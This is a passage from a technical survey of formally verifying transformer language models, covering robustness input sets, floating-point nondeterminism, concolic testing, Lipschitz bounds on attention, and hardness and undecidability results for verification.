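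Nor does robustness imply accuracy. A classifier that answers "zero" whatever it sees satisfies the formula perfectly around every image of a zero.

### What each input set leaves out

Boxes around pixel values are convenient for a verifier, and every point in one is a possible picture. But they exclude some ordinary changes, such as shifting a digit sideways by one pixel. This can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1, which is fifty times the allowance in the example. A set that permits any change to one or two pixels would cover some camera sensor faults, but not a slight brightening of the whole image.

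For text, the closest equivalent to a pixel box is a ball around each token's vector. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers, so its first layer can receive only about 50,000 different vectors at a given position. A ball contains infinitely many points, nearly all of which correspond to no text.

Ataei places the balls further inside the model, around the normalised vectors that a head reads. For most of the certificates, the radius is between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the vector's length. These vectors depend on the preceding text, so many more of them can occur, but still only finitely many for texts up to a given length. A ball that small may well contain no other text's vector, in which case the certificate covers one real text and many points that no text produces. A ball large enough to reach from "movie" to "film" also contains every other point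 within that distance. The claim is false if it fails at any of these points, even one that no text could produce. Such balls are better suited to finding how far a head's output can move if rounding in earlier layers shifts the vectors it reads.

If the permitted changes are word substitutions from a list, every input in the set is real text. In a film review, the list might allow "movie" or "picture" for "film", and the property would be that the model still classifies the review as positive. If ten words have five options each, counting the original, there are 9.8 million versions, and a computer can run them all through a small classifier. With forty such words there are $9 \times 10^{27}$. The set omits typing errors, inserted words, changes of order and paraphrases that do more than swap words. It can also include changes that ought to alter the answer. For example, "cheap" is a fair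 substitute for "inexpensive" when a hotel review describes the rate, but not when it describes the furniture. If a substitute splits into more tokens than the original word, every later token moves to a new position, so the verifier can't just replace one vector with another.

A finite set of prompts is the easiest kind to define. A template with two names and a place, filled from 100 names and 20 places, gives 198,000 prompts if the names must differ. Running the model on all of them is enough to prove or disprove a claim about the set, provided the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. Some researchers use an explanation of what the attention heads do to prove such claims with less computation. With either method, the guarantee covers only the prompts in the set, and adding a comma to the template produces a prompt that isn't in it.

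### Why "gives no harmful advice" has no comparable formula

The properties so far are inequalities between numbers that the model computes. For harmful advice, one could try to write

$$t \notin H \quad\text{for every prompt } p \in P \text{ and every text } t \in G(p),$$

where $P$ is the set of admissible prompts, $G(p)$ contains the texts that the model can generate from $p$, and $H$ contains the harmful ones. An engineer can define $P$ and $G(p)$, at least in principle. Nobody has a definition of $H$ that a computer could apply. The same dose of a medicine can be right for an adult and dangerous for a child, and the prompt may not mention who will take it.

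Verifiers can use substitutes for $H$, but using one changes what they prove. A second model could score texts for harm, but the proof would cover that model's scores, including its mistakes. A list of forbidden phrases is exact, but harmful text can easily be reworded to avoid it. Ataei's property can be the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, so a certificate might show that a head always favours "Sorry" over "Sure". However, a reply that starts with an apology can still go on to give dangerous instructions.

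Even with a perfect definition of $H$, the claim "never produces a text in $H$" is false for a program that samples from the whole vocabulary, unless $H$ is empty. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so such a program can in principle produce any text. The claim must instead bound the probability of producing a text in $H$, or cover only greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token.

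Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers cannot currently understand AI components well enough to rule out faults in them, and regard proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" as speculative. They would rather surround the model with simpler components that can catch its errors, though they point out that this also needs well-defined requirements. Some requirements on language models are exact. For example, a shopping agent must not spend more than £100 without approval. A few lines of ordinary code outside the model can enforce that rule, which is usually far easier than proving that the network will follow it.

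### Longer inputs, generated text and tools

The set $P$ is also much larger for a language model than for an image classifier with a fixed input size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts. Limiting the prompt length makes $P$ smaller, but a certificate for 20-token prompts doesn't carry over to 21-token prompts, because the extra token enters the softmax at every position that can attend to it.

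Generation makes this worse because the model's output becomes part of its next input. A verifier has only one continuation to follow if it can prove that, at each step, the model picks the same token for every admissible prompt. Branching can start at a single early step where two tokens have close scores. If the verifier can't rule out a second candidate at each of 500 steps, it has $2^{500}$ continuations to consider, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$.

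An agent that uses tools also reads web pages, files and the results of its own commands. $P$ then has to include everything these sources might return, including text written by an attacker. What they return can also depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as when it reads a file it has just changed. The property may involve more than text, since whether a command deletes someone's work depends on what is on the disk. A proof would have to model that environment as well as the transformer.

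### From real numbers to running code

Proofs usually treat a transformer as a function of real numbers, but the program that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The program rounds after each operation, so the order of the additions in a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, which is the exact answer, 1008, rounded to three digits.

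An attention head computes two such sums, the softmax's denominator and the weighted average. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that fast attention kernels (low-level programs that run on a graphics processor, or GPU) divide the keys and values into chunks, process the chunks in parallel and then combine the partial sums. How they divide the work depends on the size of the job, which includes the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together.

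*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, is the best-known account of the consequences. The same prompt can give different replies, even with greedy decoding, because the results depend on batch size, which on a public server varies with how many other people are using it. The lab found that computing one row of a matrix product by itself gave different numbers from computing it together with 2,047 other rows. Many engineers had blamed parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers every time. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since greedy decoding involves no random choice.

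Most of these differences are harmless. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against making inference deterministic, notes that the chosen token changes only when the top candidates are almost tied, although the rest of the text can then diverge. This happens often in long chains of reasoning. Cooper and colleagues cite results from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), in which accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent, and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens, across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

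Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these kernels gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an eight-billion-parameter model, with an overhead of about 61.5 per cent, and that the developers of the serving program SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* proposes generating text with the fast kernels, checking it periodically against a slower computation with a fixed order, and going back if the two differ. This limits the extra computation to requests that need reproducible output.

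Neither approach gives the same numbers on every machine. Cooper and colleagues explain that the matrix units of successive Nvidia GPU generations round differently, in ways the company doesn't document. Their kernels avoid those units and gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations in all seven test cases. But the kernels replace only the linear layers, so the attention computation could still differ between GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. *DiFR* (2025) describes how, when these networks have limited capacity, the route a user's token takes can depend on other users' requests. The output then depends on more than the user's prompt, even in exact arithmetic, so a claim about the model has to specify the whole batch of requests.

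A guarantee proved in real arithmetic can still hold after rounding if its margin is large enough. Suppose the proof guarantees a margin of at least $L$, and rounding can change the computed margin by at most $\eta$ on any permitted hardware and at any batch size. The running program then has a margin of at least $L - \eta$, which is positive if $L > \eta$. A guaranteed margin of 0.9 is probably more than enough for a digit classifier, but generated text will contain near-ties where the margin is too small. The argument also requires a proven bound $\eta$, which neither certificate in the table above provides for a deployed system.

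The verifier is itself a program that rounds numbers. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state that their soundness proofs hold in real arithmetic, but they computed their reported results in ordinary floating point. Ataei measured numerical error in certificates from an iterative solver, which stops when it is close to the optimum. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, 230 of 60,154 of the solver's raw values, which were meant as upper bounds, were lower than a value known to be attainable, by up to 0.00066.

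Ataei's correction gives a valid bound even if the solver didn't finish properly. The solver returns a multiplier for each constraint, and scaling each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results should give a bound on the objective. Suppose the sum shows that the objective is at most 4.2 plus a leftover term, $0.0001x$, which would have vanished if the multipliers had been exact. If $x$ must lie between −10 and 10, the leftover term is at most 0.001, so 4.201 is a valid bound however poor the multipliers were. A further allowance covers rounding in this last calculation. On GPT-2 the correction typically raised the bound by only $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so there is little reason to leave it out.

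### Concolic testing

A counterexample is easier to trust than a bound, because anyone can run the model on it and check the answer. Concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing uses a constraint solver to search for counterexamples. The tester runs the model on an ordinary input while tracking some of the values as formulas in an unknown $v$. Whenever the model's code compares two such values, the tester records the result. The solver then looks for a $v$ that would reverse that result, and the tester runs the model again with that input. This continues until the model's answer changes or time runs out.

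In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewrote attention in plain Python so that their tool could follow it. Their worked example takes the input pair (2, 1) and replaces the 2 with a variable $v$. The first position's scores for the two tokens, before scaling, are $3(v+1)^2$ and $6(v+1)$, or 27 and 18 at $v = 2$. Softmax programs usually subtract the largest score from all the others before exponentiating, to avoid enormous numbers, and finding the largest requires a comparison. The solver therefore looks for a $v$ that makes the second score larger, and any value between −1 and 1 does.

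The tool can't treat the exponential symbolically, so it replaces each exponential with its current numerical value. In the example, the solver's formulas keep the attention weights at 0.998 and 0.002 for every $v$, but at $v = 1$ the model's two scores are equal and each token gets a weight of 0.5. The solver can therefore miss inputs that would change the answer. The tool can't report a false alarm, because it runs the original model on every candidate before reporting it.

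Hong and colleagues tried to change the predictions of a one-layer transformer with 8,747 parameters on 100 images of clothing by altering one pixel in each, with a limit of an hour per image. Their method, which first tries the comparisons that seem to influence the output most, succeeded on 67 images. A version that tried comparisons in the order they arose succeeded on 65 and solved about twice as many constraints per success. On a two-layer model with 103,795 parameters, the simple ordering succeeded on 11 of 29 images, while the guided search with a time limit on building each constraint succeeded on 7. Some constraints in these experiments took up more than a gigabyte.

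Each success disproves local robustness for one image and shows which pixel to change. The guided search failed on 33 images with the smaller model, and these failures are inconclusive. There may be no such pixel, or the search may have run out of time or missed one because of the fixed exponentials.

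## How far a small change of input can move an attention output

A bound on how fast a model's output can change could settle the cases that a search like Hong and colleagues' leaves open. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

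If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built to have small constants, show how this gives a certificate. With Euclidean distances, no change to the input $x_0$ smaller than

$$r = \frac{m(x_0)}{\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{Lip}(f)}$$

can change the label, where $m(x_0)$ is the margin between the two highest scores. The $\sqrt{2}$ allows for the correct score falling while the runner-up rises. The image of a zero in the previous section had a margin of 2.8. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.02 moves that image a distance of $0.02 \times 28 = 0.56$, so any constant below 3.5 would certify the whole box. Once the constant is known, the certificate requires only a single run of the model.

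For most layers, an upper bound on the constant is easy to find. A linear layer's constant is $\lVert W \rVert$, the largest factor by which its matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero has a constant of 1. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the individual layers' constants.

### Why dot-product attention has no constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. An example with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number that also serves as its query, key and value, so that the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i x_j$. The tokens are 0, $a$ and $-a$. The first token's scores are all zero, so each token gets a weight of one third and the first output is 0. If the first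 token moves from 0 to a small number $t$, its scores become $t^2$, $at$ and $-at$, and its output becomes

$$f_1 = \frac{t\,e^{t^2} + a\,e^{at} - a\,e^{-at}}{e^{t^2} + e^{at} + e^{-at}} \;\approx\; \frac{2a^2 + 1}{3}\,t .$$

The rate of change is 1 at $a = 1$, 67 at $a = 10$ and 6,667 at $a = 100$. Since $a$ can be any number, no finite constant bounds the rate for all inputs.

The rate grows with $a^2$ because the scores change at a rate of $a$, which shifts weight between values that are $a$ away from zero. In Kim and colleagues' general proof, the rate contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is unbounded if the tokens can lie arbitrarily far apart. The rate remains unbounded when bias terms are added to the queries and keys.

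The softmax isn't responsible for this growth. Ataei proves that the attention weights move in total by at most half the range of the score changes:

$$\sum_j |\alpha_j' - \alpha_j| \;\le\; \tfrac12\Big(\max_j (s_j' - s_j) - \min_j (s_j' - s_j)\Big).$$

The number of tokens does not appear in this bound. In the example with $a = 10$, moving the first token by 0.01 raises one score by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, so the weights can move by at most 0.1 in total. They move by 0.068, but the output moves by 0.67 because the weight shifts between values that are 20 apart. The earlier paper *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives a constant of one half for the softmax under all the usual measures of distance.

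The steep rate applies only over a short distance. An attention output is a weighted average, so in the example it stays between $-a$ and $a$ as long as the first token does. With $a = 10$, moving the first token by 0.3 brings the output to 9.5, and moving it further adds little. Attention with bounded values can therefore switch quickly from one value to another, but its output stays bounded.

### Normalisation makes the constant finite

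In a trained transformer, the normalisation before each attention layer keeps the head's input vectors within a fixed distance $R$ of zero, which depends only on learned parameters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that on such inputs a head without a causal mask satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \sqrt{3}\,\lVert W_V \rVert \sqrt{\kappa^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

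where $n$ is the number of tokens. With a causal mask, $n+1$ replaces $4n+1$. The bound grows with the square root of the length and, for large $R$, with $R^2$. Suppose $\kappa$ and $\lVert W_V \rVert$ are both 1 and every token's vector has length 15.5, about the average that Castin and colleagues found in one layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The bound for 100 tokens is then about 8,300.

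They also proved that the worst case grows with $\sqrt{n}$ at practical lengths. One reason is that many positions can attend to the same token. If $n$ positions copy one token and that token moves by a distance $\delta$, each of the $n$ outputs moves by $\delta$, so the combined output moves by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$. This growth partly depends on measuring the change at all positions together. For the output at a single position, the same derivatives give a bound of $\lVert W_V \rVert (1 + 2\kappa R^2)$ at any length. A verifier that needs only the last position's output can use that bound for the last attention layer, but earlier layers pass on changes at every position.

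Castin and colleagues measured the rate at actual inputs by running extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* through BERT. It grew roughly with $n^{1/4}$, so quadrupling the length multiplied it by about 1.4 instead of the worst-case 2. It grew with $\sqrt{n}$ on inputs they constructed to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2, however, the rate could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ on ordinary text. They attribute this to longer inputs having larger vectors after normalisation, so $R$ rises along with $n$.

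They also give a bound that doesn't depend on length, but it contains the factor $e^{2\kappa R^2}$. With the same numbers as before, this factor alone is around $10^{208}$. Dividing a head's output by this bound would guarantee a constant of 1, but would shrink the output to almost zero.

Normalisation limits the sensitivity of the attention layer, but it can amplify the changes that reach that layer. It divides by the spread of a vector's entries, so it greatly magnifies small changes to a vector whose entries are nearly equal. Only the small constant in the denominator bounds this magnification. If that constant is $10^{-5}$, a common choice, normalisation can magnify a small change by a factor of up to 316 before the learned scale is applied.

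Some newer attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, even on bounded inputs. The weights in selected-token attention can jump, and even a small jump rules out a finite constant. The bounds above therefore don't apply to models such as GLM-5.3.

### How sensitive GPT-2's attention weights are

Ataei measured how far small perturbations could move the attention weights in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of about 20 tokens each. Every vector a head reads, including the one that provides the query, could move anywhere within a ball of the kind described earlier. For each token, Ataei computed a lower and an upper limit on its attention weight and took the difference between their logarithms. The table gives the median over heads, prompts and positions, using the token with the widest range in each case.

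| Perturbation, as a share of each vector's length | Median range of the log weight | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 0.2% | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.65 | 14 |
| 2% | 5.24 | 189 |

The range is 240 to 265 times the relative perturbation. At a perturbation of one per cent, the upper limit on the least certain weight is 14 times the lower limit, so the limits give little information about which tokens the head would attend to.

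The true ranges may be narrower than these limits, because the calculation lets every score take its worst value independently of the others. A large factor can also apply to a tiny weight, such as one that rises from 0.001 to 0.014. Still, some perturbations in the table are as large as those that occur in practice. Rounding a vector to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can shift it by up to about 0.4 per cent of its length, and the limits for a shift of that size differ by a factor of nearly three. The usual effect is much smaller because rounding errors rarely line up in the worst direction, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

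### Attention designed to have a constant

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\lVert x_i W_Q - x_j W_K \rVert^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_Q = W_K .$$

A distant token now gets a very small weight, and this weight shrinks faster than the token's value can grow. If the scores in the three-token example are $-(x_i - x_j)^2$, the first output changes at a rate of

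$$\frac{1 + 4a^2 e^{-a^2}}{1 + 2e^{-a^2}},$$

which is 1.42 at $a = 1$, practically 1 at $a = 10$, and never more than 1.65. Queries and keys must share one matrix, because with two different matrices the constant can again be infinite. The bound for the full layer doesn't depend on how large the inputs are. It still grows with their number, in proportion to about $\log n$ if one measures the largest change in any entry, and to about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ for Euclidean distance.

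They tested for a drop in performance by training small models at a fixed learning rate to predict the next character of English text. The scores in this table are losses, so lower is better.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best result at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| L2 with a shared matrix | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2 divided by its own bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

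Dividing the layer's output by the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant makes that constant at most 1. This clearly hurt performance at a given depth, but extra layers recovered most of the loss. The dot-product models failed to train with more than 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained stably with 18. The comparison is somewhat biased toward L2 attention, because dot-product transformers usually need a carefully scheduled learning rate.

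### Why bounds for whole models become useless

An ordinary transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the addition can have a constant of 2, because the original change and the layer's response may point in the same direction. GPT-2 small has 24 such additions, so the product of their constants would be $2^{24}$, nearly 17 million. If each layer had a constant of 10, each addition could have a constant of 11, and the product would be about $10^{25}$.

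A network's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the product of its layers' constants. Suppose one layer multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged and have a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants treats each layer as if it received the change in the direction it amplifies most, and at the input where it is most sensitive.

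In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to control this product during training. They removed layer normalisation, divided attention scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$, and limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also replaced the residual sum with a weighted average of the residual stream and the layer's output, so that if every layer had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the whole stack would too.

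This worked on a small scale. A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare's text had a bound below 2 and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Results, measured by the share of next tokens predicted correctly, were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Accuracy | Training tokens |
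|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Strict limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Looser limit | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Loosest limit | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |

LipsFormer, an earlier design, replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity and layer normalisation with centring, but doesn't limit the weights during training. Keeping the bound at 10 reduced accuracy to just over half that of the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of $10^{264}$. With that bound, the certified radius would be below $10^{-263}$ even for a margin of 10, which is far smaller than rounding error.

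The measured activations suggest that the bound greatly overstates the model's sensitivity. Over 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The constraints also let the model train stably without layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz transformers currently suit stable training better than certification, and they know of no Lipschitz transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified image classifiers to billions of parameters, but leaves out attention because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

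A robustness claim concerns only the inputs near one example, where the rate can be far below the global constant. In the three-token example with $a = 10$, the rate is 67 when the first token is 0 but only 0.009 when it is 1, because nearly all the weight is then on one token and small score changes barely move it. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a local bound that takes the distribution of the weights into account, and a training penalty that lowers that bound. A certificate needs a bound over the whole set of permitted inputs, because the rate may be higher elsewhere in the set. If the first token is allowed to move from 1 to 0, for example, the bound must cover the rate of 67. The exact worst case over such a set can be very hard to compute.

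## Why the worst case is hard to compute

A verifier that could always compute the exact worst case could settle every robustness claim. Whether a verifier can compute it in a reasonable time depends on what the claim allows to vary. In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most researchers believe is false.

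### One attention head

Take a single head and one direction in its output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens. Let $z_i$ be the vector at the query's position, $z_j$ the vector at each position it attends to, and $h_j$ the value of token $j$ along the chosen direction. Each vector can vary within its own set. The worst case is

$$p^{\star} = \max_{z}\ \sum_j a_j\, h_j(z_j), \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad s_j = \frac{z_i W_{QK} z_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

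In the preprint that contains the GPT-2 certificates, Ataei works out which versions of this problem have efficient algorithms.

| What can vary | Computing the worst case |
|---|---|
| The scores, each in its own interval, with fixed values | Efficient |
| The keys and values, in boxes or ellipsoids, with a fixed query | Efficient |
| Every token, over a list of candidates | Efficient |
| The query and one key, in boxes | NP-hard |
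| The same, when the score can move by between 1.12 and 2 | No efficient algorithm guarantees a bound within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP |

The first version can be solved mostly by sorting the tokens by value. Raising a token's score raises the output if the token's value is above the current output, and lowers it if the value is below. In the worst case, therefore, the tokens with the highest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. In the three-token example from the first section, the scores were 2, 1 and 0 and the values 1, 0 and −1. If each score can move by 0.5, raising the first and lowering the other two gives an output of 0.802, while raising the first two and lowering the third gives only 0.670. With $n$ tokens, only $n+1$ such splits need to be compared, instead of all $2^n$ combinations of high and low scores.

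If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one varying token. The output is a ratio of two sums, and it can exceed a number $\lambda$ exactly when some choice of tokens makes

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(h_j - \lambda) > 0 .$$

Each term involves one token, so an algorithm can maximise each term separately and add the maxima. The total falls as $\lambda$ rises and reaches zero at $\lambda = p^{\star}$, so bisection on $\lambda$ can find the worst case.

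Suppose one token has a score and value of 0, while another has a score of $t$ and a value of $2 - t$, where $t$ can be any number between −1 and 1. The attention output exceeds a threshold $\lambda$ when the total of $e^{\text{score}}(\text{value} - \lambda)$ over both tokens is positive. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the total is largest when $t = 0.5$, where it equals 1.65 − 0.5 = 1.15, so the output can exceed 0.5. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the total is largest when $t = -0.5$, where it equals 0.61 − 1.5 = −0.89, so the output cannot exceed 1.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the largest total is zero, so the worst-case output is 1. Combining the second token's highest score with its highest value would give an output of 2.19, but no single $t$ produces both.

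Each further key adds one term, so the method stays fast for long inputs. Ataei used it to find the exact worst case in 17,280 settings that covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. However, a fixed query is a strong assumption after the first layer, because earlier attention has mixed other tokens into the vector at the query's position. Changing those tokens changes the query too.

The same method handles listed substitutions, because a program can fix each candidate for the query in turn. In the earlier example of forty words with five options each, this takes only about a thousand query-key scores. The method again works for a head in the first layer, where each vector depends on a single word.

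### How two tokens can encode a graph problem

The worst case becomes hard to compute when the query and a key vary together. Ataei proves this with a reduction from maximum cut, an NP-hard problem. Given a network of nodes joined by edges, the task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

The construction needs one head and two tokens. The key's vector has an entry between −1 and 1 for every node, and the sign of the entry assigns the node to a group. The query's vector has two such entries for every edge. The head's matrix $W_{QK}$ encodes which nodes each edge joins, so that an edge can contribute up to 4 to the score before scaling if its two nodes have opposite signs, and nothing if both are 1 or both are −1. Intermediate values can't raise the maximum score, because the score is linear in each entry. The key has a value of 1,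 and the query attends to itself with a score and a value of 0. The head's output therefore rises with the score, and the largest output corresponds to the largest cut.

For a triangle, the scaled score is one third of the number of edges cut. At most two of the three edges can run between two groups, so the largest score is 2/3 and the largest output is 0.661. Cutting all three would give 0.731, so the output exceeds 0.7 exactly when all three edges run between the groups. Whether this can happen is easy to check for a triangle, but a network of 100 nodes has about $6 \times 10^{29}$ possible divisions, and an efficient algorithm for checking such thresholds on heads of this kind would solve maximum cut for every network.

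Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. An efficiently computable upper bound that was always within 1/200 of the output's range from the true maximum would give the maximum cut to within four per cent. Håstad proved in 2001 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within about six per cent, unless P = NP. This argument for attention requires scores that can move by a moderate amount, so it doesn't rule out accurate bounds for small perturbations, where the scores barely change.

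The score interval widths are realistic. At a perturbation of one per cent, the GPT-2 measurements in the previous section imply that the computed score intervals were at least 1.3 wide in the median case. But those perturbations were balls, and the hardness proof depends on the corners of a box. For two tokens in balls centred on zero, with fixed values, the worst case is easy to compute. The complexity for balls with more keys or varying values is still unknown, so neither hardness theorem covers the GPT-2 experiments.

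### Softmax or the query-key product

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi write that transformers are harder to verify than feed-forward networks and that "softmax attention is the reason". Ataei argues that the difficulty comes from the product of a varying query with a varying key, not from softmax by itself.

Both papers prove the sorting result, and much of their disagreement comes from what they mean by difficulty. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mean the precision that existing verifiers lose when they replace the softmax with a simpler bound. This loss can be large. On their digit classifiers, solving the softmax step exactly increased the share of certified images several times over. Ataei means the computing time that any exact method would need. Sorting is fast, so the softmax step can't be what makes the problem NP-hard.

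However, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's results also show that softmax is only part of the practical problem. On classifiers with all ten digits, the exact softmax step raised the certified share from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, but only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.03$. They prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so, as they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations, any remaining looseness comes from information that the intervals leave out. For example, two scores may be unable to reach their worst values on the same image, or a token's worst score may never occur together with its worst value.

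The query-key product isn't necessarily where verifiers lose the most precision. Ataei estimated how much each operation loosens a standard verifier's bounds on blocks of GPT-2. With softmax counted as one operation, the activation function in the feed-forward layers and the product of attention weights with values together accounted for 79 to 92 per cent of the estimated looseness. Ataei is right that the query-key product makes the exact problem hard for one head, but handling it better may not tighten a whole model's bounds very much.

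Attention is only one source of hardness. Researchers had already proved that verifying ordinary feed-forward networks is NP-hard, and some hardness results for whole transformers require neither a sharp softmax nor a query-key product.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a whole model produce a given output. The models are encoders, which read a complete text and return one answer, such as whether a message is spam. Many verification tasks involve checking whether such an input exists. For instance, to verify that a filter rejects every message with a banned word, one has to show that no message containing the word makes the filter answer "accept".

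The question has been proved undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every encoder, however long it runs. The proof uses encoders that accept texts of any length and use numbers of unlimited size. These encoders also use hard attention, which averages over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, and a position encoding that includes the sum of all positions so far.

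The proof starts from an undecidable puzzle. Given a finite set of tile types and rules about which types can be next to each other, a player must fill a triangle of some size, with a given first tile and a given last tile. Writing the triangle row by row turns it into a text with one token per tile. The encoder's first two layers calculate each token's row and column. In the third layer, one head attends to the next tile and another to the tile in the same column of the next row, which is $i+1$ tokens later for a tile in row $i$. The fourth layer combines the checks. The encoder accepts a text only if it is a valid tiling, so deciding whether it accepts any text would decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

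This left open whether ordinary softmax attention causes the same problem. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it does, for a simpler model with two attention layers, no position encoding and no mask. In the construction, all queries and keys are zero, so every token gets the same weight and each head computes a plain average. These averages show how often each symbol occurs, and two layers with feed-forward networks are enough to test polynomial equations in those counts. For example, a transformer could accept exactly the texts in which the square of the number of a's is one more than twice the square of the number of b's, such as "aaabb". No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts any text. *The Role of Logic and Automata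 in Understanding Transformers* (2025) derives a similar result for hard attention from the same fact about polynomial equations.

Removing attention doesn't avoid the difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) reports similar results for state space models, a recurrent alternative to transformers.

### Limiting precision and length

The 2024 paper by Sälzer and colleagues shows that storing each number in a fixed number of bits makes it decidable whether an encoder accepts any text. With $b$ bits there are only $2^b$ different numbers, so a sufficiently long text contains stretches that can be removed without changing the encoder's answer. If the position encoding repeats at regular intervals, any encoder that accepts some text also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. A program can therefore decide the question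 by trying every text up to that length, though this would take far too long in practice.

Without the restriction to repeating encodings, the question is provably NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. A NEXPTIME-hard problem has no efficient algorithm, even if P = NP.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the question is even harder for transformers with masks in which each head reads one token, breaking ties by position. It is then EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. This is because a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with $N$ can implement a counter that runs up to $2^{2^N}$, or about $10^{308}$ for $N = 10$. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be about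 that long, so testing would never find it. The result also holds for fixed-precision arithmetic if the order of operations is fixed.

Limiting text length reduces the difficulty further. If the running time may grow with the maximum length itself, the problem for Sälzer and colleagues' encoders is NP-complete. This means it is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly check that an encoder accepts a given text. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) counts only a few papers on verifying transformers and describes general results on when verification is decidable as unexplored.

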